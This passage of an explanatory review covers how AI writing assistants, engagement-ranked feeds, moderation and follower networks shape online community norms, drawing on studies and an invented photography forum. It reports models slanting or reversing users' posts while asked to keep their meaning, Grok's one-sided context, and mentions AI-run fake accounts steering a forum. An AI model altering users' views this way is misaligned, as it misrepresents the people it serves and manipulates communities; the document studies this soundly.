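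It is also unclear whether people would give more varied answers than models. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, but people have made that comparison since ancient Greece. The team tried to collect human answers for a small pilot, but left them out because it suspected most had come from language models.

They also found that more demanding requests, such as asking for the startling imagery of a poet who avoids clichés, reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 34% of the answers that could be classified. The number of distinct ideas did not reliably rise. Users can therefore partly avoid the most common idea by asking differently, but beginners who all type the plain question will mostly get answers about rivers.

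### Edits that lean the same way

Opinions are closer to norms than metaphors are. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) test what happens to people's opinions when a model polishes their writing. They gave nine models from five families human-written Twitter posts on six topics, with requests such as "Make the following post more engaging". They also gave the models single-sentence arguments on eight topics to turn into posts. Abortion was in both sets, so there were 13 topics in all. They told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning.

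Five classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), based on which side's human-written texts its embedding was closer to. Together they put 87% of the human-written Twitter posts on the correct side. The bias of an edit is the new score minus the original one. The main analysis included only edits that stayed on the writer's side, since few people would publish a post that contradicts their view.

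Even among these edits, Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, moved posts towards "in favour" on five of the six Twitter topics and towards "against" on atheism. Other models showed broadly the same pattern, with no clear bias on a few topics. The five topics include both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the slant may come from a tendency to make posts more upbeat. On a forum whose members disagree about harsh replies, that tendency would favour those who want gentler ones.

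Tsirtsis and colleagues also measured how often edits ended up on the opposite side from the original. The table gives these rates for Gemma and for GPT-5.6 Luna, a proprietary OpenAI model.

| Topic | Gemma: against to in favour | Gemma: in favour to against | Luna: against to in favour | Luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
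| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Abortion (Twitter posts) | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Luna reversed fewer posts, but the two models leaned the same way on every topic in the table except atheism. Some reversals look like missed sarcasm. For example, one writer mocked the alarm about cracking ice and added the tag #climatechangehoax, but Ministral 3 8B returned an earnest post about thinning ice tagged #ClimateAction.

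The classifiers are a weak point because they learned from human writing and might mistake polished, cheerful prose for support. When Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views, the measured bias moved as expected, so the scores do respond to real slant. Human readers would still need to confirm that an edit scored as neutral is neutral.

A model's stated opinions only roughly predict how it edits. The correlation between the two was 0.41 across models and topics. The models expressed favourable opinions of atheism when asked directly, but their edits tended to push other people's posts against it.

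### How a small shift grows

If an assistant shifts each post slightly, readers may adjust their own opinions and then write posts that the assistant shifts again. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe this loop by extending the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people repeatedly average their original opinion with the opinions around them. Each person's next opinion is

s × (own original opinion) + (1 − s) × (average of neighbours' opinions as they appear in posts).

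- **Stubbornness** is s, the weight that people keep giving to the opinion they started with. At s = 1 nobody would ever change their mind.
- **Neighbours' influence** makes up the rest. Each person gives some neighbours more weight than others, and the weights add up to 1.
- **The AI** changes how opinions appear. A neighbour with opinion x seems to have opinion mx + (1 − m)v, where v is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion that it leaves unchanged. At m = 0.9, the AI moves every opinion a tenth of the way towards v.

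Suppose the opinion is approval of harsh replies on the photography forum, measured from 0 to 1. The forum's average is 0.5, and the assistant's neutral point is a gentler 0.3. Let s = 0.3 and m = 0.9. A member of the blunt camp starts at 0.6 and has neighbours who average 0.5. After the assistant edits the neighbours' posts, those posts suggest an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.48. The member's next opinion is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.48 = 0.516, compared with 0.53 without the assistant. In effect, the member gives 30% weight to their original opinion, 63% to the neighbours' real opinions and 7% to the assistant. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and whose opinion never changes.

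The assistant's one-off shift, B, is the change it makes to the forum's average before anybody responds. Here it is 0.02 towards gentleness, a tenth of the distance from 0.5 to 0.3. After one round of reading and writing, members' average opinion has moved by 0.014, after two rounds by 0.023 and after three by 0.028. It stops when the total shift, D, reproduces itself from one round to the next, so that D = (1 − s)(mD + B). Solving for D gives

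D = B × (1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − m)).

With these numbers, the multiplier is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.07) = 1.89, so the shift of 0.02 grows to about 0.038. The formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others.

Amplification depends heavily on stubbornness (s). The multiplier is 4.7 at s = 0.1 but only 0.91 at s = 0.5, where the forum moves less than expected from the assistant's first round of edits.

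Tsirtsis and colleagues concentrate on the average opinion, but convergence is about how far apart people are. Their update rule also gives the gap between camps. The table applies it to two camps of equal size that start 2 points apart on the forum's 10-point scale, again with s = 0.3 and m = 0.9. Members give equal weight to everyone within a camp.

| Attention members give their own camp | Final gap without the assistant | Final gap with it |
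|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| 80% | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The assistant narrows the gap most when the camps ignore each other, because it is then their only shared influence. When members listen to both camps equally, they move closer together anyway, and the assistant only shifts the average. Two separate forums are like two camps that ignore each other, so if the model is right, a shared assistant should do more to make different communities alike than to unite a community whose camps already argue with each other. If each camp had its own assistant, with its own neutral point, the gap could widen.

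### Real networks and a real feature

Because real networks are lopsided and edits don't move every opinion by the same fraction, Tsirtsis and colleagues ran simulations on a sample of Twitter with 81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower links, using opinion shifts they had measured in Gemma's edits. They chose some users at random to have every post edited. The average opinion on abortion started out against and became more favourable as the share of users with edited posts grew. Simulations on Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

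When 60% of users adopted the AI, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. That is the largest ratio from many combinations of settings, and a ratio can be high just because the one-off shift is tiny. A more useful finding is that opinion moved furthest in populations that were almost evenly divided, when the AI favoured the smaller side. The photography forum is also almost evenly divided.

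The simulations do not show who decides which way an AI leans. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this by auditing "Explain this post", a feature on X for which Grok writes three short points of context about a post. They took 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts that were still online and ran each one through Grok five times, using the instructions X had published. A second model, GPT-5.4, classified each of the 1,170 resulting points as for abortion, against it or neutral.

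For pro-choice posts, 35% of the points supported the post's stance and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most points supported the stance and only 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated measurements, Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated that Grok's rate of support was 24 percentage points higher for pro-life posts than for pro-choice ones, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Without the one that asks for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", the difference was no longer statistically significant. That guideline accounted for most of the slant in the context Grok supplied. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that current EU law would prevent this, because slanted context can be legal and accurate.

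The audit is small, covers only posts from 2016 on one topic, and measured Grok's output without testing whether it changed readers' minds. It supports the convergence view in one respect, since a company can change what every user of a feature reads by editing a single line. But it also complicates the claim that all models lean the same way. Gemma's edits moved posts on abortion towards the pro-choice side, while Grok's explanations favoured the pro-life side, so someone who writes with Gemma and reads with Grok encounters both leanings.

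### How well the model fits a forum

Tsirtsis and colleagues chose their values for stubbornness rather than estimating them from a real community, and the choice matters because the multiplier falls below 1 somewhere between s = 0.3 and s = 0.5. In extra simulations, they let stubbornness vary, so that people gave less weight to their original opinion as the posts around them moved away from it. People with more extreme opinions also used AI less in these simulations. The average opinion moved further in the AI's direction when extreme users gave up AI more readily, and less far when stubbornness weakened more readily.

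But in these simulations, disagreeing with surrounding posts can only make people less stubborn. Real people might become more stubborn instead, much as the observers in Dong and colleagues' synchrony experiments reacted against what others were doing. For example, a blunt member who notices that every critique now has the same cheerful, polished tone could respond by being even blunter.

The formula also assumes that everyone uses the assistant for every post. If only a fifth of the forum's members do, and if their opinions are typical and everyone listens to everyone equally, the final shift falls from 0.038 to about 0.009. The effect will be smaller still if newcomers rely on the assistant and the regulars whom everyone reads do not. People can also reject a suggested edit, and companies can withdraw the feature, as LinkedIn did in 2026 after offering to improve users' posts for more than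 two years.

The hardest assumption to defend is that opinions can stand in for norms. The model captures one part of a norm by separating what people think from what their posts suggest. In the forum example, members' approval of harsh replies settles at 0.462, but their edited posts imply approval of only 0.446, so members continue to believe that the others are slightly gentler than they are. The perceived norm has moved by 0.054, more than the approval behind it. But the model leaves out praise, reprimands and bans, which are how members learn that a standard is more than somebody's opinion.

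Anthropologists who study how people learn norms often describe many people putting the same pressure on one learner, almost the reverse of one teacher with many pupils. Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers*, call this concerted transmission and list social norms as an example. When a BaYaka man in the Congo Basin boasts, for instance, groups of women mimic and laugh at him. Like one-to-many teaching, concerted transmission makes people within a group alike, but it preserves differences between groups and resists new ideas. If a beginner follows an assistant's advice and fifteen regulars object, the beginner will probably learn the forum's norm and forget the assistant's. Beginners are more likely to learn the assistant's norm if they ask it instead of posting, or if the regulars also use it to write their objections.

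In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) distinguish a regularity in how people use language from a norm. They point out that studies of AI-assisted writing mostly cover single sessions, so they can't show when a regularity becomes a norm. Suppose the assistant starts every critique with a compliment, and soon most critiques on the forum begin that way. The descriptive norm has changed, but the compliment becomes an injunctive norm only when members start to disapprove of people who leave it out.

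## The view that engagement-ranked feeds divide communities

An engagement-ranked feed can show a forum's blunt and gentle camps different selections of its replies, both with too many that provoke a reaction. Unlike an assistant that opens every critique with a compliment, it may not push both camps in the same direction. People who think such feeds divide communities argue that members mistake the selection they see for the norm and act on it, which gives the feed more of the same kind of reply. In Lloyd's *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026), the psychologist Jay Van Bavel compares social media to a funhouse mirror that distorts society's reflection. Members could respond to a distorted picture of their forum in several ways, though, and only some would drive the two camps apart.

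### What people learn from and what feeds amplify

Nobody on the forum can weigh every member's opinion, so people use shortcuts to decide whom to learn from. In *Algorithm-mediated social learning in online social networks*, Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues (2023) use the acronym PRIME for four of these shortcuts, which lead people to learn readily from prestigious, ingroup, moral or emotional information. On the forum, such information could be a tip from a prize-winning photographer, a post by someone on their own side, an accusation that people who replace the sky in their pictures are cheats, or a furious reply.

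These biases once served people well, as Brady explains in the Scientific American article *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other*. Copying a successful person is an efficient way to learn, and noticing who breaks moral rules lets a community punish them and keep cooperating. But people also react more to posts about successful people and rule-breakers than to other posts, so a system that ranks posts by predicted reactions will favour them even if no engineer intended that. Brady and colleagues call the result functional misalignment, because social learning helps people cooperate and solve problems while the ranking serves to keep them on the platform.

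The shortcuts then start to fail. Prestige is a less reliable guide for learners when people can fake it. Moral complaints fill the feed whether or not offences are common. And if the feed favours the most extreme members of each camp, both camps will think they disagree more than they do, which psychologists call false polarization. In the invented forum from the first section, gentle members made this error when they put the blunt camp's approval of harsh replies at 9 instead of 6.

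The claim that ranking amplifies such posts has good support, at least for Twitter. Milli and colleagues compared different orderings of posts for the same users, to rule out the possibility that emotion and engagement are linked only because people choose to follow angry accounts. The engagement-based algorithm selected more emotional, partisan and hostile posts than either chronological order or an ordering based on what users said they wanted to see. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines the values expressed in the X feeds of 715 Americans and, as its title indicates, traces the value misalignment to tensions in what people engage with. For example, a forum member who sincerely values kindness may still open threads where people are quarrelling.

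Ranking is not the only source of negativity. Joshua Jackson, who co-wrote the PRIME paper, has since argued that people also turn negative to stand out from their peers. His reason, according to Harvard Gazette's *Does vitriol make you feel special?* (2026), is that negative information is more varied than positive information. Someone who comments after twenty people have written "lovely light" can most easily say something new by finding a fault. If Jackson is right, switching the forum to chronological order would not remove all the pressure to be harsh.

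### Four experiments on a simulated platform

The next step in the argument is that people who see an unrepresentative feed misjudge the norm. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four preregistered studies of this claim, with a total of 7,295 participants. The researchers built a simulated social media environment and ranked its posts with algorithms that weighted passive engagement (such as lingering on a post) and active engagement (such as liking one). A simulation can isolate the effect of ranking, which on real platforms is mixed with the effects of users' habits and the accounts they follow.

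The studies left prestige off the list and focused on political content that was ingroup-aligned, moral or emotional. They measured what appeared in the feeds, participants' sense of how normal it was to post such content, and their intentions to post it. The engagement-based algorithms amplified this content until it was overrepresented in the feeds. Participants then overestimated how normal posting it was, and this misperception statistically accounted for at least some of the feeds' effect on their intentions to post more of it.

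The evidence that feeds change perceived norms is stronger than the evidence that perceived norms change what people intend to post, because researchers can assign people a feed but can't directly assign them a belief. A feed full of angry posts might make someone angry, and the anger could raise both their estimate of how common such posts are and their wish to write one. Intending to post is also quite different from posting, particularly on a real forum where other members will remember it.

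The researchers also tried bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that opposing camps both value. It reduced ingroup, moral and emotional content as intended, but participants then underestimated how normal some of that content was, so a calmer feed is not necessarily more accurate. A newcomer to the photography forum who has seen only friendly critiques might be shocked by harsh replies to their first picture.

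Ordinary perception may contribute to errors in both directions. *Morality in the anthropocene*, a review of moral psychology online, describes experiments in which people overlooked things that rarely appeared and reported seeing very common things that were absent. Members who read harsh replies all day might start to read neutral ones as harsh. Such misreadings would add to the distortion from ranking.

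It is hard to say when somebody has misjudged a norm. Brady's *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), a field experiment on the platform Bluesky, found mixed effects on perceived norms. Its referees raised this problem before the experiment began. One pointed out that a person who sees more emotional posts could reasonably call them more common because more people see them. Suppose 10% of a forum's replies are harsh but account for 18% of the replies that members read. A member who answers "18%" has overestimated how many of the replies people write are harsh, but has accurately described what members read. Brady's revised plan used the share of all posts written on Bluesky, after some filtering, as the true figure.

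Another referee was concerned about approval. A feed that raises members' estimate of how acceptable harsh replies are may be correcting an earlier underestimate. The feed may also change how acceptable they actually are. If members come to approve of harshness and correctly perceive that others do too, the injunctive norm has changed. To support the claim that feeds divide communities, a study has to show a change in what members do or approve of, not only that they have false beliefs about each other.

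### What happens if members copy the majority

Misjudging a norm changes conduct only if people act on what they see, and the way they do so matters a great deal. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson studied one possibility, conformist transmission, in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). People who copy a random member of a group that is 70% mild have a 70% chance of becoming mild, so on average the group stays as it is. Conformist learners have a better than 70% chance, so the majority grows. Boyd and Richerson wrote this as

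next share = p + D × p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1),

where p is the present share of a behaviour and D is the strength of conformity. At D = 0 people copy at random. The last bracket is negative when p is below one half and positive when it is above, so conformity shrinks minorities and enlarges majorities.

Suppose each forum member reads three replies and then writes in the style of the majority. This is conformity at full strength, D = 1. If a share p of replies is harsh, the chance that all three are harsh is p³, and the chance that exactly two are is 3p²(1 − p). The share of harsh replies in the next round is the sum of these, 3p² − 2p³.

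Suppose that 30% of replies in the blunt camp and 10% in the gentle camp are harsh, and that members read only replies from their own camp. (These numbers are invented, like those in the first section.) After one round, the share of harsh replies falls to 21.6% in the blunt camp and 2.8% in the gentle camp. Both shares keep falling because they are below 50%, the tipping point above which harshness spreads and below which it dies out.

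A ranked feed changes which replies members see and copy. If a share p of replies is harsh and the feed is twice as likely to show a harsh reply as a mild one, harsh replies make up 2p / (1 + p) of what members see. In the blunt camp, 30% of replies are harsh, but they make up 46% of what members see. Under the copying rule, 44% of replies in the next round are then harsh. In the gentle camp, 10% of replies are harsh and they make up 18% of what members see, which leads to 8.7% in the next round.

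| Share of harsh replies | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt camp, no amplification | 30% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Gentle camp, no amplification | 10% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Blunt camp, harsh replies twice as likely to appear | 30% | 44.2% | 66.7% | 89.6% |
| Gentle camp, harsh replies twice as likely to appear | 10% | 8.7% | 6.9% | 4.6% |
| Both camps in one feed, harsh replies twice as likely to appear | 20% | 25.9% | 36.9% | 55.9% |

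With amplification, the gap between the camps grows from 20 percentage points to 85 in three rounds. The feed treats both camps the same way, and members of both overestimate how common harshness is, but only the blunt camp becomes harsher. In the gentle camp, harsh replies are still a clear minority of what people see, so members who follow the majority stay mild. A survey that finds this misperception in two communities therefore does not show that both are changing in the same direction.

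The tipping point has moved because harsh replies can now be a majority of what people see without being a majority of what they write. Setting the next share equal to the present one, and excluding the cases where everyone or no one is harsh, gives p² + 8p − 1 = 0. The solution is about 0.123, so harshness can take over a camp in which seven out of eight replies are mild.

If the two camps are the same size and share a single feed, everyone draws on a pool in which 20% of replies are harsh. This is above 12.3%, so both camps turn harsh and the forum becomes more uniform.

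### When amplification splits the camps

In this model, amplification drives camps apart only when the tipping point lies between them. Otherwise, it moves them in the same direction or doesn't change their direction. The table shows what happens to camps that start at 30% and 10% under different amounts of amplification.

| How much likelier the feed is to show a harsh reply | Tipping point | Result |
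|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 50% | Both turn mild |
| 1.25 times | 34% | Both turn mild |
| 1.5 times | 23% | Camps split |
| 2 times | 12% | Camps split |
| 3 times | 5% | Both turn harsh |

The camps split when the feed is between about 1.3 and 2.2 times as likely to show a harsh reply. More amplification is worse for civility, but past a certain point it reduces division because both camps turn harsh. Finding less polarization on the platform with the more aggressive ranking therefore would not refute the theory. The starting positions also matter, since camps at 40% and 30% would both turn harsh if the feed were twice as likely to show a harsh reply.

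Conformity keeps harshness down in the gentle camp, although in the blunt camp the people who copy the majority are the most at risk from a distorted feed. If members copied at random, the share of harsh replies in both camps would rise each round to whatever the feed showed. With harsh replies twice as likely to appear, the gentle camp stays gentle only if D is above about 0.86, which is a lot of conformity to assume in people who also like to stand out. At D = 0.5 the camps can still split, but only if harsh replies are between about 1.2 and 1.5 times as likely to appear.

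The camps must also be well separated, because a fairly small share of replies from the other camp is enough to turn both harsh. Suppose a tenth of the replies each camp sees come from the other camp, still with doubled amplification and full conformity. The gentle camp then rises from 10% to 12% in the first round and keeps rising as the blunt camp gets harsher.

In the model, members treat a leaked reply from the opposing camp as one more example to copy, but real members might not. According to the PRIME account, people learn especially from their own group. Gentle members who see the blunt camp at its worst may become gentler to distance themselves from it. A shared feed could then widen the gap, and false polarization would widen it further by making the other camp look worse than it is. The model includes neither this reaction nor moderators, who can delete harsh replies before anyone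 copies them.

The example also describes only conduct. Members who copy harsh replies may still dislike harshness. If so, only the descriptive norms of the two camps diverge, and each harsh reply adds to the pluralistic ignorance that produced it.

### Whether people discount what they see

Critics of this view can reply that feeds are unrepresentative but do little harm, because members know this and correct for it. Anyone who has used a social media site for a few years has noticed that quarrels rise to the top and can allow for that, just as newspaper readers know that most flights land safely even though they mostly read about the crashes.

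Some evidence suggests that people do not simply infer a norm from whatever an algorithm recommends. *Recommended to you* (Geber and Stahel, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,021 people saw a post for or against digital immortality, the use of chatbots or avatars to interact with the dead. The post was labelled as recommended by a social contact, recommended by an algorithm, or popular (for example, "most read"), or it had no label. The labels had no detectable effect on how common or acceptable participants thought it was to discuss the issue or act on it, and people who valued algorithms more did not respond differently.

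This is only weak support for discounting. The labels didn't raise perceived norms, as they should have if people automatically treated recommended posts as evidence of what others do. But the algorithm label didn't lower perceived norms compared with the unlabelled post either, as it should have if people automatically discounted what an algorithm had picked. The experiment also varied the label on a post, while the PRIME account is about repeatedly seeing the same kind of post. In the four simulated-feed studies, where the mix of posts did change, participants misjudged the norm.

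Discounting properly is also difficult. A member would have to know how much the feed favours harsh replies, and platforms such as X do not publish their current weights. The member also never sees the mild replies that would correct the impression. Even people who judge the amount of bad content correctly can draw the wrong conclusion from it. The Americans in Lee and colleagues' survey had a good idea of how much toxic accounts post, yet greatly overestimated how many such accounts there are. Brady and colleagues suggest making amplification more transparent, which could help members learn how much the feed favours harsh replies but would not obviously stop them from overestimating how many people write them.

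In the copying example, about 83% of the blunt camp would have to discount harsh replies to keep the share of those replies from growing. Members who discount know that harsh replies are twice as likely to appear, so they count each one as half a reply. Two harsh replies and one mild one then make a tie, which they settle by tossing a coin. If everyone does this, the share of harsh replies falls from 30% to 27% in the first round, and the amplified feed no longer turns the camp harsh. If only half of them do, the share rises to 36%.

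Members would also have to start discounting the feed early. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that debates about whether feeds change individual beliefs miss a second effect, in which people who post learn from the ranking what spreads, and this gradually changes what is available for everyone to see. A member can discount a feed that exaggerates how many harsh replies there are, but the corrected estimate becomes less reassuring as people write more of them. In the example, the tipping point for a camp in which everyone discounts is about 41%, and the blunt camp passes it after one round of copying the feed uncritically. If all its members began discounting after that, harshness would still spread, though much more slowly.

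## The view that rules, members and networks matter more than AI

People who think AI plays a minor part in norms believe that moderators, members who resist the majority and people's freedom to choose whom to follow matter more than the feed does. The copying model in which an amplified feed turns a camp harsh leaves out all three.

People who hold this view can point to how much communities on one site differ. Members of r/AskHistorians and members of a meme subreddit use the same app and can ask the same assistants for advice, yet one-line jokes are what people come for in the meme subreddit and can be removed from r/AskHistorians. The AI that both communities share can't explain this difference, but their rules and members can. The AI could still be changing both communities in the same way, which comparing them at a single moment would not reveal. Changing a rule and seeing what people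 do is more informative.

### Posting the rules on r/science

In 2016 the subreddit r/science had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators. Matias ran a field experiment with the moderators, described in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (2019). For 29 days, software pinned a message to the top of randomly chosen discussions. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the message warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic remarks and medical advice, and gave the number of moderators. The moderators arranged not to see which discussions had the message. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions of journal articles, with 18,264 comments from newcomers.

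Without the message, a first-time commenter had a 52.5% chance of complying with the rules, judged by whether moderators let the comment stand. The message raised that chance by about 8 percentage points. It also increased the number of newcomer comments by 70% on average, although some people had feared that strict rules would scare newcomers off. Moderators may therefore have had more comments to remove, even though a larger share complied. If both averages apply at once, 100 newcomer comments become 170. About 103 of them stay up, compared with 53 before, and moderators remove 67, compared with 47.

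This is good evidence that a community can change conduct without changing the ranking. The pinned message also created something close to common knowledge, since everyone in the thread could see it. But the message both stated a norm and threatened removal, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Matias also couldn't tell whether the message made newcomers behave better or attracted better-behaved newcomers, because his software recorded only people who commented.

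The effect also depended on the kind of discussion. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, Matias (2016) found that posting the rules in question-and-answer sessions with scientists cut newcomer comments by about 65%. The reason is unclear because there were only 24 such sessions, he had not planned the comparison, and the message posted in them was longer and worded differently.

Reminders of norms may achieve less when nobody enforces them. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested messages shown to people entering a simulated feed, in an experiment with 4,081 participants. Some messages drew attention to descriptive norms and others to injunctive norms, but none significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts. This experiment and the one on r/science differ in too many ways to prove that enforcement explains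 their different results, though r/science did have 1,200 people ready to enforce the norms in its message.

### Which norms are local

Some of what r/science forbids is forbidden almost everywhere on Reddit. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) used 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 subreddits. Each subreddit had its own classifier, which predicted what its moderators would remove. The researchers looked for comments that at least 85 of the 100 classifiers predicted would be removed, and from these they identified eight "macro norms", including norms against misogynistic slurs, racist or homophobic hate speech, personal attacks and abuse of moderators.

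Other norms are shared by communities of the same kind. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) found that news subreddits were 1.58 times as likely as others to have rules about links and outside content, and meme subreddits 2.75 times as likely to have rules about karma, Reddit's points for popular posts. Some norms are specific to one community, such as the agreement on r/nosleep to treat every story as true. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) counts only violations of macro norms in 97 popular subreddits, and acknowledges that this misses comments that break only a local rule.

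How much assistants make communities alike depends on which layer of norms they affect. An assistant that tells a newcomer not to insult people adds little uniformity, because nearly every subreddit already enforces that norm. It could add more by eroding local norms, but its general advice is most likely to be wrong about those, and moderators have the most reason to correct it there.

### How communities write and change their rules

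Rules can also become alike without AI. In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, researchers interviewed 40 leaders of subreddits, fan wikis and servers in the Fediverse, a network of independently run sites that exchange posts. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (Kiene, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these leaders had started by looking for a template in another community, and some never changed a word of what they copied. Several Fediverse leaders copied the rules of mastodon.social, the largest server, because they wanted to look responsible to the people who run other servers and can block those they distrust.

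Leaders on Reddit and the wikis can't block each other's communities, and they more often used rules to set their own apart. One leader ran two question-and-answer subreddits, one with strict rules and the other with loose ones, to serve people who wanted either style. Kiene and colleagues deliberately chose communities with similar rules, so the interviews explain why leaders copy rules but don't show how many do. Anyone who finds that forums' rules have grown more alike since 2022 would still have to account for ordinary copying before attributing the change to AI. Moderators who use a model to draft rules may simply be using it as their template instead of mastodon.social.

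Ordinary members have a say in some communities. One subreddit's moderators surveyed members every quarter, and another's polled them about unpopular rules, repeating the poll a month later if the vote was split. Fediverse leaders, who often pay for the server themselves, tended to decide alone.

Leibmann and colleagues used archived web pages to follow 67,545 rules in 5,225 subreddits from 2018 to 2023. A set of rules lasted 378 days on average. To learn how members judged their moderators, they used a language model to classify 3.8 million posts and comments about governance. On average, 11% were positive and 32% were negative. After a community added a rule, the positive share rose by 0.61 percentage points and the negative share fell by 0.77, but after about six months neither share differed reliably from its level before the change.

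That gain was small and temporary, and the study had no comparison group of communities that left their rules unchanged. Leibmann and colleagues suspect that members were partly responding to seeing moderators act. Their data cover posted rules but not enforcement, so they can't show whether conduct changed. The r/science experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for the power of rules than this larger study.

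### How a committed minority overturns a convention

Members can also change a norm without the moderators. Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online for *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players were paired at random and each typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own and their partner's choices, but every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name, even when it didn't match their partner's.

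In the five groups with less than 25% confederates, the old name stayed in use. On average, only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, between 72% and 100% of the other players switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

A simple rule explains why a quarter of a population can be enough to change which name the rest use. Suppose players remember their last 12 partners and use whichever name most of them used. If 15% of the population always uses the new name, the chance that at least 7 of 12 partners used it is about 0.07%. If 25% does, the chance is about 1.4%, roughly 20 times as high. Each player who switches by chance makes the new name slightly more common for everyone else. Below the tipping point, these players meet the old name again and switch back,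 while above it, players adopt the new name faster than they abandon it. Centola and colleagues' version of this model puts the tipping point at 24.3% in large populations, but they stress that 25% is not a universal figure. For example, people who remember more of their past encounters are harder to tip.

Real norms may also be harder to overturn than the names for a face in the experiment, which nobody cared about. A member of the gentle camp on the photography forum has more to lose by becoming harsh than the few cents at stake in the experiment. Moderators can also ban a committed minority, which nobody in the experiment could do.

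Other features of a forum make the minority's task easier. According to Centola and colleagues' supplementary materials, any player could meet any other, and each had about one meeting per round. On a forum, a few people can write much of what everyone reads, as toxic accounts do on Reddit, so a group far smaller than a quarter of the membership might be enough. A ranked feed could lower the number further. If it were twice as likely to show the minority's posts as other people's, a seventh of the members would supply a quarter of what everyone sees.

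Bots complicate the argument that members matter more than AI. On a forum with 2,000 active members, about 670 new accounts would make up a quarter of the total. Centola and colleagues mention people whom the Chinese government has reportedly paid to steer conversations on the social network Weibo. Recruiting 670 such people is expensive, but one person with a language model could run as many accounts if moderators didn't notice. The norm would still change through members copying each other, but AI would have supplied the minority that started the change.

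### A platform of artificial users

The network of who follows whom could divide a community even if nobody set out to change it. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested this on a simulated platform with 500 users, all played by the language model GPT-4o-mini. Each user's persona, including age, religion, party and hobbies, was based on a respondent to a survey of American voters. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from accounts they didn't.

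The users sorted themselves by party. On an index from −1 (all links within a group) to 1 (all links between groups), the average score was −0.84, so about 92% of links stayed within a group. The top tenth of users had 75% to 80% of all followers. More partisan users also had slightly more followers and reposts, with correlations of about 0.1.

Larooij and Törnberg attribute these results to how reposts build the network. When a user reposts a stranger, the user's followers see the post and some of them follow the stranger. The stranger's next post then starts with a larger audience and collects more reposts, so popular accounts keep growing. Because users mostly repost people they agree with, the new links mostly connect people on the same side.

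The pair then tried six remedies in a more extreme form than a real company would accept, to see the most each could achieve.

| Remedy | Inequality of attention | Sorting by party | Advantage of partisan users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in chronological order | Much lower | No improvement | Larger |
| Favour posts with fewer reposts | Lower | No measurable change | No measurable change |
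| Show more posts from the other party | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Favour posts that score high on empathy and reasoning | Higher | Slightly weaker | Much smaller |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hide biographies | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Even the slight improvement in sorting is uncertain. Favouring empathy and reasoning brought the index to −0.74 on average, but one of the five runs without a remedy also ended at −0.74.

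Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. That is too strong, because popular posts filled half of every timeline in their simulation, which is a simple kind of engagement-based ranking. When a chronological feed replaced this ranking, the most-followed account had 56 followers on average instead of 203. The ranking therefore caused much of the concentration of attention, but not the sorting by party, which was just as strong without it. The simulation supports the view that networks matter more than AI in explaining division, but not in explaining who gets attention.

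### What artificial users can show

A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a pattern, given the way its simulated users behave, but it can't show that real people behave that way. A language model playing a Republican may follow other Republicans because it was told to play one, while the real voter behind the persona might follow a football team and some relatives. Larooij and Törnberg warn that the models may carry social biases, and they treat their findings as a starting point. They got similar patterns from two other language models, but models resemble each other in much of what they write, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups of people.

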